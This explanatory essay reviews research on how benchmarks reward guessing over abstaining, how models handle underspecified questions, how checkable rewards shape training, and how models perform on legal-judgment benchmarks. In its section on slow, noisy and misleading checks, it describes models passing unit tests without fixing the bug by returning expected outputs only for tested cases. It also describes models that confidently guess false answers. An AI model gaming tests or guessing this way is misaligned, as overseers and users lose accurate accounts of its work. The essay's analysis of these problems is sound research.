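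The first five entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard have pass rates between 41.8% and 45.9%. With 122 tasks, the standard error of the gap between first and fifth is about six points if their results are independent, so the test can't reliably rank them even though they fail more than half the tasks. Their average scores are further apart, from 69.8% to 77.4%, because partial credit gives a nearly finished job a higher score than one that went wrong at the start.

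## Questions with missing information: answering, asking or abstaining

GDPval's prompts give the full context, and GPT-5 did worse when researchers removed details from them. Most benchmarks also use complete questions, so they don't test whether a model can detect that a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

Suppose the builder asks whether the five-week delay was reasonable but doesn't say when the steel arrived. The question is underspecified, meaning it leaves out a fact the answer depends on. The model has to notice that the date is missing, then decide whether it matters. If storms had stopped work for all five weeks, the steel date would probably make no difference. If the date does matter, the model can ask for it, assume the steel came late and say so, or give separate answers for late and on-time steel. It can also abstain, which means declining to give a definite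 answer.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes underspecified questions, which nobody can answer without the missing fact, from ambiguous ones, such as a question about the notice period when the contract gives each side a different one. The best reply may be to give both periods in one line, so the user doesn't have to explain which one they meant.

### When guessing pays

On a typical benchmark, a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores nothing. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this for right-or-wrong grading in general and use birthdays as an example. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know". When they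 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c = 1 and 75% when c = 3. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. One abstains on those 40 questions, and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong.

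| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to guess | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Rewarding abstention can set the same threshold. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns r and a wrong answer earns none, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being correct is above r. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model this way, with a stated reward for abstaining between 0.2 and 0.8.

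Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, attributes errors to both pretraining and scoring. Pretraining makes errors unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training data. Later training is meant to correct them, but developers who optimise for accuracy reward the model for guessing.

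Epoch AI's results on SimpleQA Verified fit part of this account. Models almost never declined questions once Epoch AI told them that guessing carried no penalty, so they respond to the scoring rule. But Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined most of the questions without that instruction, so right-or-wrong benchmarks evidently don't lead every developer to make a model that always guesses.

The theory also leaves out ambiguous questions. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't cover this, because nothing in the prompt or response shows what the user meant.

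The same arithmetic extends to asking. Suppose a clarifying question inconveniences the user by the equivalent of k points and raises the chance of a right answer from p to q. Asking is better than guessing when (q − p)(1 + c) is greater than k. For the notice period, p is 0.5 if the two meanings are equally likely, and q is 1. Asking is therefore better when k is less than 0.5 if errors carry no penalty, or less than 2 if c = 3. On most benchmarks nobody is there to reply, so a clarifying question scores zero.

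### Tests of abstention

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions have no answer, but that a model can avoid false statements by abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on abstention, using 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some questions lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. Others have a false premise, an unclear intention or an answer that nobody knows. The benchmark also includes matters of opinion and events too recent for the model's training data.

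The researchers took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. An AI judge then decided whether each response abstained, counting caveats and requests for more information as well as "I don't know". The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they started from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had focused on, and often made up the missing facts. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but their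 abstention stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test, so this may not hold for every reasoning model.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions, first with the right answer among the options and then with a wrong answer in its place. With the right answer available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

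A test with only unanswerable questions would therefore have ranked ChatGPT Astra far above Terra, mostly because Astra abstains more in general. That caution may be reasonable, since a model that can't work out the answer also can't determine whether the answer is on the list. But an abstention score is hard to interpret without the abstention rate on answerable questions.

### Choosing what to ask

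QuestBench tests whether a model can identify the fact a problem is missing. Li and colleagues removed one necessary fact from each problem and had models choose, from a list, a question that would make the problem solvable. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, the model should ask how many she started with, not how many she ate. Some of the planning problems, which involve stacking blocks, have the same shortest solution whatever the missing fact is. The right choice for these is "No questions needed", so they also test whether the model can tell when it doesn't need the missing fact.

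| Type of problem | Best score |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, as equations | 99.3% |
| School mathematics, in words | 94.1% |
| Logic puzzles | 49.9% |
| Planning with blocks | 47.3% |

Models from 2024 and early 2025 had thus already saturated or nearly saturated the mathematics problems. The logic puzzles are larger, averaging 38 variables instead of about four. Being able to solve the complete puzzle didn't help much. When Li and colleagues kept only the puzzles whose complete versions a model had solved, its score for choosing the question rose by at most about one point.

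These low scores are weak evidence about judgment, though. A conventional search program found the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems. The puzzles have a definite answer that a program can check, and they are hard because they require a lot of searching. A lawyer deciding what to ask a client has no list of options to search, and has to consider which facts the client is likely to know.

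### Coding agents with vague instructions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested newer models on longer tasks. They took 300 software and database tasks and added three to five gaps or contradictions to each. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, who supplies a missing detail only when asked about it. The table shows how often each model completed a task at least once in three attempts.

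| Model | Database, full details | Database, must ask | Software, full details | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never completed without asking, whereas a programmer's guess about a vague request is often good enough. An agent also fails if it misses a single detail. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61% of the missing details in the database tasks. If it recovered each detail independently at that rate, it would recover all four in a typical task only 14% of the time.

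Asking about everything wastes the user's time, so Trinh and colleagues score agents by the harmonic mean of the share of missing details they recover and the share of their questions that are relevant. An agent that recovers four of five details by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 recovered 23% of the details, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 59%, but nearly two thirds of Gemini's questions were irrelevant.

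Many of the gaps became visible only once the agent started work. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 61% of the missing details when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had just the task description. Asking questions only at the start would therefore miss most of these details.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, found that coding agents can recover much of the performance they lose on vague issue reports by asking questions. They had GPT-4o write vaguer versions of 500 real software issue reports, mostly by leaving out code and error messages. When its instructions required it to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports. It explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and gained only slightly more information.

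Fixing a bug usually affects a small part of a program. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that when an agent builds software from scratch, a missing requirement can affect the whole architecture. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this kind of project and separately scores what the agent learned from a simulated client and whether the finished software works. If only the software were scored, an agent that asked good questions but wrote bad code would look the same as one that never asked.

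### Missing the gap or answering anyway

A model that answers an underspecified question may have failed to detect the missing information, or it may have detected the omission and answered anyway because its training favoured complete answers. One way to distinguish these explanations is to ask the model whether a question is ambiguous, then compare its answer with its response when a user asks the question itself.

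*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When asked to answer, they requested clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

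The gap between recognition and behaviour is probably smaller than it appears from these figures, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called a random 70% of questions ambiguous would correctly label 70% of the ambiguous ones without being able to recognise ambiguity.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting needless questions. They gave agents either the full or the vague version of an issue and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking.

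| Model | Encouragement | Failed to ask when needed | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Weak | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Weak or strong | 100% | 0% |

With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to and less often when it didn't. It could evidently tell the two versions apart but hadn't been asking as often as it needed to. Llama asked about nearly everything, which suggests that it couldn't tell them apart. Qwen never asked, so its results don't show whether it could tell them apart.

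More recent evidence also suggests that models can recognize a problem without acting on it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with obstacles they could not remove. The agents found evidence of the obstacle early but kept working. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a human changed what they did next, but not how they diagnosed the fault. Without the tool, GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol made an average of 10 or 11 more tool calls after finding the evidence. With it, they made about two to four.

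*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a simple classifier detected missing information from a model's internal activity, including on other datasets with the same kind of gap. This shows that the activity contains a signal that information is missing, but not that the model uses the signal when choosing a reply. The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer.

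Reluctance to ask is unlikely to explain all the failures. On QuestBench, a model only has to pick the right option from a list, so it gains nothing by ignoring a gap it has seen. Even the best model picked wrongly on about half of the logic puzzles. In a separate test, Li and colleagues let models reply "not sure" to planning problems, 41.8% of which were unsolvable as stated. Three leading models gave that reply in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases. Models therefore seem to see fairly obvious gaps, such as those in a short question or a stripped-down bug report, and answer anyway, but they seem to miss gaps that take a long search to find.

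Both problems may respond to training. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model by rewarding relevant questions that recovered missing details. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports progress from a reward that favours shorter reasoning.

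However, encouraging models to stop and ask can make them give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* also included tasks with temporary faults that cleared up after two failed attempts. When GPT-5.6 Terra had a tool for calling a human, it sometimes gave up before the fault cleared, and its success rate on these tasks fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

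## How automatically checkable rewards shape what models learn

Trinh and colleagues could train a model to ask better questions because each task had known gaps, and training could reward any question that filled one. Developers use the same approach on a far larger scale in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is verifiable if it comes from an automatic check, such as an exact match with a known answer. A program can check whether a model gave the right notice period for the warehouse contract, but no program exists that can check whether the builder's delay was reasonable.

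### One round of training

Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the check is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and confirm that it behaves as it should. In one common method, a round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random.
2. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt 1 if it passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
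3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's own. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make the words and actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

The model can learn without being shown a correct solution. If it reads error messages more often in attempts that pass than in attempts that fail, training will gradually make it read them more often.

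When all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 25% chance of fixing the bug will get a mix of passes and failures in 90% of rounds, but one with a 1% chance will get a mix in only 8%. The method therefore works best on tasks a model can already do occasionally.

*Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as coding tasks with tests, from problems that need a stored answer the model can't see, such as competition mathematics. Lookup questions also need a stored answer, and they are among the easiest problems to check. But rewarding a model for naming David Hibbett's university teaches it nothing about where other biologists studied. Rewarding it for a successful web search can teach it to write better queries and keep looking, which helps with later questions. This may partly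 explain why BrowseComp is close to saturation while tests of recall are not.

### Slow, noisy and misleading checks

A modest training run with 1,000 problems and eight attempts at each produces 8,000 attempts to check. If unit tests take five seconds per attempt, one computer can check them all in about 11 hours, and many computers can share the work. An expert who spent an hour on each attempt, roughly as long as GDPval's expert comparisons took, would need about four years of full-time work. Some results, such as whether a new research direction paid off, take years to arrive however many experts are available.

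An unreliable check also slows training. Suppose a grader should give good answers 1 and bad answers 0, but gives the wrong mark with probability *e* in either case. Good answers then average 1 − *e* and bad ones *e*, a difference of 1 − 2*e*, and each mark has variance *e*(1 − *e*). The number of marks needed to tell good answers from bad is proportional to *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)². This expression is about 0.06 when *e* is 5% and 1.3 when *e* is 30%, so telling them apart takes about 22 times as many marks with the worse grader.

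More grading doesn't help if the check consistently rewards the wrong thing. A model can sometimes pass unit tests without fixing the bug, for instance by writing code that returns the expected output only for the tested cases. Suppose 2% of attempts pass this way. On an easy bug that the model properly fixes 20% of the time, one in eleven passing attempts is a cheat. On a hard bug that it properly fixes 1% of the time, two in three are. Training on these tests can therefore reinforce good programming on easy bugs but cheating on hard ones.

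Code that passes the tests without gaming them can still be unacceptable. METR reported in a March 2026 note that project maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the program, which unit tests rarely measure.

*Verifier engineering is the moat*, a company blog post about building these checks, gives two simpler examples. If a model has to find outliers in data and the usual answer is "none", it can earn most of the reward by always answering "none". The post suggests penalizing a missed outlier as much as a false one. A check can also be too strict and reject a correct number because the model wrote it as text.

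### Wei's argument

Jason Wei, who led the work on SimpleQA, argues in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. For example, a sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid quickly. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check for the purposes of training.

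| Wei's condition | Fixing a bug that has tests | Advising on the builder's delay |
|---|---|---|
| There is an objectively right answer | Mostly | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | Not for a lawyer |
| Many answers can be checked at once | Yes | Only with a model as judge |
| The check closely tracks real quality | Partly | Uncertain |
| The check can rank answers, not just pass or fail them | If it counts the tests passed | With a rubric |

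Wei expects AI to become disproportionately strong at checkable tasks and to improve much more slowly at others, because a neural network learns through a huge number of small adjustments. A fast, accurate check makes each adjustment more useful and allows more of them.

Wei's historical evidence is that AI has solved nearly all the benchmarks that meet the five conditions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, so hardly any older benchmarks fail the conditions and there is little to compare the solved ones with. Pass rates on Agents' Last Exam also challenge the argument, since they were low in July 2026 despite the benchmark's fixed checks. Wei could reply that developers had not yet trained models on such tasks. Pass rates had risen by November, which fits that reply, although the tasks had also changed. But the argument becomes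 hard to refute if every low score on a checkable task is attributed to a lack of training.

Checkability doesn't guarantee sudden progress either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce a large jump on easily checked programming tasks. By August 2025, developers had scaled it up a great deal without producing a very large jump. Greenblatt measured progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, which is a real but moderate acceleration.

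### METR's tests of judgment

If easily checked rewards drive progress, models should improve fastest where such rewards exist and lag where feedback is unclear or slow. Kinniment and colleagues found roughly this pattern in METR's update of 20 November 2026, with time horizons on the software tasks doubling about every 110 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

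Two of the tests involve judgment. In the first, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. A good design has to measure something important that existing tests miss. No program can check whether it does, and a researcher may not know until someone has built and run the evaluation.

Newsroom America reports that none of the designs was useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It doesn't explain how the two findings fit together. Both can be true only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Even if they conflict, the ratings show an improvement that the count of useful designs doesn't.

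In the second test, models score philosophical arguments from a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). METR (2026) traces the dataset to the paper *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* in its summary of tests on Opus 5.5. Models do worse than people on this test, and disagreement among the raters probably can't explain the whole gap, because the highest possible score must be at least as high as the one people reached.

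LMCA also separates whether a task requires judgment from whether its answers are hard to check automatically, which the evaluation-design test combines. Rating an argument takes judgment, but once people have rated it, a program can compare a model's rating with theirs. A developer with enough rated arguments could therefore use the ratings as a verifiable reward, just as stored answers are used for mathematics problems. This is expensive because the developer must pay qualified people to rate thousands of arguments. If models still trailed people after such training, the usual explanation, that nobody can check the answers cheaply, would not fully account for the gap.

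### The same split in tests of single models

METR also tests some of Anthropic's models before release, and its summaries show a similar contrast. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A model graded by unit tests doesn't have to make these choices, because the tests fix in advance what counts as success.

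METR used tasks of both kinds in its September evaluations. It tested Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 on LMCA and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The competition meets Wei's conditions well because a clock and an accuracy target show who did better and by how much. METR (2026) also gave Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

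In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its strong speedrun result and information from Anthropic. The limit to "verifiable tasks" matters because a fast speedrun is little evidence of whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question. Anthropic could review and edit this summary before METR approved the final text, as it could with the September summaries.

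In tests of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found a contrast even closer to the one between lookup and judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model's help. One group worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged the model highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis.

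But it also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as with earlier models. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work, and was poor at judging which technical details mattered most. No report in the exercise so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model's usefulness, measured in time saved, grew quickly, but a known weakness in judgment remained.

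All these results fit the checkable-rewards explanation, but they don't rule out others. An evaluation design for METR is hard to check, but producing one also requires originality and knowledge of what METR already has and needs. METR's staff have that knowledge and a model may not, so some of the gap could come from missing information, as it did when Trinh and colleagues removed details from software tasks. A better test would keep the task and the information the same and vary only whether the model had trained with an automatic check.

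### Whether gains in mathematics and code carry over

Training on checkable tasks could improve judgment indirectly. A model that learns to test its own assumptions while fixing bugs might also test them when advising the builder. According to Newsroom America, the central question in METR's update is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three: a general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, models trained to reason at length jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to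 check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, even though a program can score it. Models must write machine-learning code in at most five attempts, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, gains in programming didn't fully carry over even to a similar programming task, and progress depended on which checkable tasks developers trained on. The evidence is thin because WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also notes that developers changed several things at once, including how much computing power models use to answer.

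Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained less than the ordinary models they were built from, which comes closer to an experiment. A plausible cause is that training problems nearly always have an answer, so a model earns no reward for saying that a fact is missing. Two pairs of models are too few to settle this. Trinh and colleagues found carry-over between software and database tasks, but that evidence is limited too, because both kinds of task had gaps that the researchers had planted and could check.

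Evidence from real work is mixed too. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection, and that people disagree about why. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23% in March. Success rates also didn't closely track how easily the work could be checked. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, although programs can test code.

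A clear specification may help as much as an easy check. Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which turns C code into a form a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, much longer than the tasks that agents' measured time horizons suggest they can complete. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people expected. The requirements for a C compiler are already written down, so the agent doesn't have to decide what a client needs, as it would with an ordinary software request.

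### Whether the gap is only a delay

The main reply to Wei's argument is that developers can make judgment checkable enough to train on. They can replace the unit tests with a rubric, have a model score each attempt against it, and reinforce the attempts that score above average. This extends reinforcement learning to medical advice, legal memos and other open-ended work. It meets three of Wei's five conditions, because a model judge is fast, it can mark many answers at once, and a rubric ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Whether the score reflects the quality of the answer depends on the rubric and the judge.

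The first lawyer's rubric favoured the answer to the builder's question that gave no verdict, so training on it would make a model less likely to give one. Training on the second lawyer's rubric, which favoured the other answer, would make verdicts more likely. Each model would score higher on the rubric it was trained on by learning one lawyer's view of good advice. Developers could train on rubrics from many lawyers, but where the lawyers disagree, the model would learn a compromise or whichever view was more common.

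Like unit tests, rubric rewards can teach a model to earn points without doing the real work, in this case judging which fact decides the dispute. The best evidence that training had improved judgment would therefore be higher ratings, on tasks unlike those in training, from experts who didn't write the rubrics.

METR's evaluation-design ratings are evidence of that general kind, since its own researchers score the designs. The ratings rose from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't improve without an automatic check. The rise fits the view that judgment is improving as software skills did, but later. The ratings don't show whether rubric rewards, carry-over from mathematics and code, or larger models caused the improvement.

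It also gives no estimate of how long the delay might be. Two verbal ratings a year apart can't establish a doubling time, and each new rating requires researchers to read and assess the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The effort of checking judgment therefore makes it slower to measure as well as to train, so forecasters will have much less data on how fast judgment is improving than on how fast coding is.

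## Measured gaps in law, medicine and finance

Law and medical schools have long tested people's judgment, so both fields already have questions and human scores to compare models with. The human scores matter because judgment questions may be harder for people too. Suppose a model gets 90% of lookup questions and 60% of judgment questions right. If lawyers score 95% and 65% on the same questions, the model trails them by five points on both and has no special weakness in judgment. If lawyers instead score 95% and 90%, the model trails them by five points on lookup and 30 on judgment.

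### A Chinese law benchmark with both kinds of question

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) compares 12 models with six legal professionals on 8,385 multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. The questions cover 20 abilities, from the exact meaning of legal terms to conflicts between law and morality. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did best of the models, averaging 64% against the professionals' 88%.

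Liu and colleagues conclude that models handle fixed formats well but do much worse when a question involves ambiguity or a conflict of values. The models' scores for individual abilities only partly support this conclusion. The table shows four abilities close to lookup and four close to judgment, although Liu and colleagues don't use these labels.

| Kind | Ability | DeepSeek-R1 | Professionals | Shortfall |
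|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Exact meaning of legal terms | 68.0% | 85.9% | 17.9 |
| Lookup | Precise reading of provisions | 64.4% | 89.6% | 25.2 |
| Lookup | Details of court procedure | 48.4% | 87.4% | 39.0 |
| Lookup | Choosing and citing the right law | 53.0% | 92.6% | 39.6 |
| Judgment | Managing conflicts between law and morality | 75.0% | 83.0% | 8.0 |
| Judgment | Judging the boundary between law and morality | 67.6% | 86.7% | 19.1 |
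| Judgment | Inference from unclear legal texts | 60.7% | 88.9% | 28.2 |
| Judgment | Decisions under uncertainty | 48.8% | 89.6% | 40.8 |

R1's average shortfall was 30 points on the four lookup abilities and 24 on the four judgment abilities. Choosing which law to cite arguably takes judgment, but counting it as a judgment ability only brings both averages to about 27 points. R1 did badly on decisions under uncertainty, as the researchers' conclusion implies, but it did just as badly on the details of court procedure, where the rules are written down. Its largest shortfall, 51 points, was on combining laws from different fields, which requires both knowing several statutes and deciding how they fit together.

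R1's shortfall seems to depend more on where the questions came from than on the kind of ability tested. For most abilities, Liu and colleagues kept or adapted questions from legal exams. For six abilities that they call "soft intelligence", including the two about morality, they had a language model write the questions and told it to give each one a single correct answer with a clear legal basis. R1 fell short by an average of 15 points on these six abilities and 28 on the other 14. Law students also rated every question, partly on whether it had only one right answer, and the researchers dropped those with low ratings. Moral conflicts that pass these checks may not be very hard to resolve, so the benchmark tests judgment mainly in cases where the answer is fairly clear.

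Legal lookup can be hard even without conflict. In *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split all 306 Chinese national statutes into 64,849 entries and asked ten models where particular provisions appear. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. Averaged across the models, accuracy on the exact paragraph was only about a third of accuracy on the article. DeepSeek-R1 named the right article 55.8% of the time but scored 67% on managing conflicts between law and morality, even after a standard correction for guessing among four options.

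Few lawyers could recite article numbers from memory either, but they would look them up. Letting a model do the same may not be enough. Xu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that models were also weak at retrieving provisions by search, partly because several versions of the same statute circulate online. In LexGenius, adding retrieved documents to the prompt lowered one small model's average from 58.5% to 52.2%. But those documents came from other benchmark questions, not from the statutes, so this result is weak evidence of how much a proper law library would help.

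### Ordinary meaning, rules and precedent

Each LexGenius question has one right option, but courts often rule on the meaning of words that people understand differently. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the central dispute was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". US judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand such a word, and Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models. The right answer depends on how people use the word, so researchers can survey them to create an answer key.

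*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' answers to 138 insurance disputes with those of 1,338 people from an earlier survey. In one dispute, the question is whether a policy that covers car accessories covers a GPS device broken inside the car in an accident. Each model was asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some changes in wording should make no difference, such as ending the question with "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". Others should reverse the answer, such as asking whether the driver is *not* covered. Small changes in format led to very different conclusions, and the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. A lawyer could exploit this by trying several phrasings and showing the court only the one that favours the client.

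The result is weak evidence that current models have a gap in judgment. The researchers tested GPT-4 and 14 models with publicly available weights. They measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply, so the models could not reason before answering. They also did not test the same phrasings on questions with a stated answer. A model that changes its verdict when "yes" and "no" swap places might do the same when asked about a notice period, and then the fault would have little to do with judgment.

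Another set of experiments, reported in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026), found that models apply rules much as people do. The experiments used cases in which a rule's text and purpose can conflict. For example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the text of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose, while a badly behaved pet monkey does the reverse. People and models rated how far they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule.

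In the first experiment, the researchers compared 115 people with four models, including GPT-4o. Both the text and the purpose affected people's ratings and those of every model. The researchers also wrote new cases that had never been online, so the models couldn't have memorised people's answers. People gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases, which the researchers hadn't expected, and so did all four models, although nobody had described this difference to them.

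Later experiments brought the total to 13 models, and text and purpose still influenced ratings when the researchers changed the instructions or the rating scale. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most of the models with an adjustable reasoning setting. The models matched people's average ratings better than the spread of those ratings. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 1.16 for people and 0.57 for GPT-4o, even though the researchers had adjusted each model's randomness to match people's as closely as possible.

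The two studies may disagree because they tested different models, but their questions also differ. In the restaurant cases, the designers decided in advance what the text and purpose implied, and the analysis measures whether each had an effect on average. A model can pass that test and still misjudge individual borderline cases like the GPS device. The insurance study compares answers dispute by dispute, which is more demanding. Models seem to have learned what people consider when they apply a rule, but it's less clear that they weigh those considerations as people would in a close case.

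Survey responses are a sensible answer key for ordinary meaning, but the right key for a court's decision is less obvious. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant.

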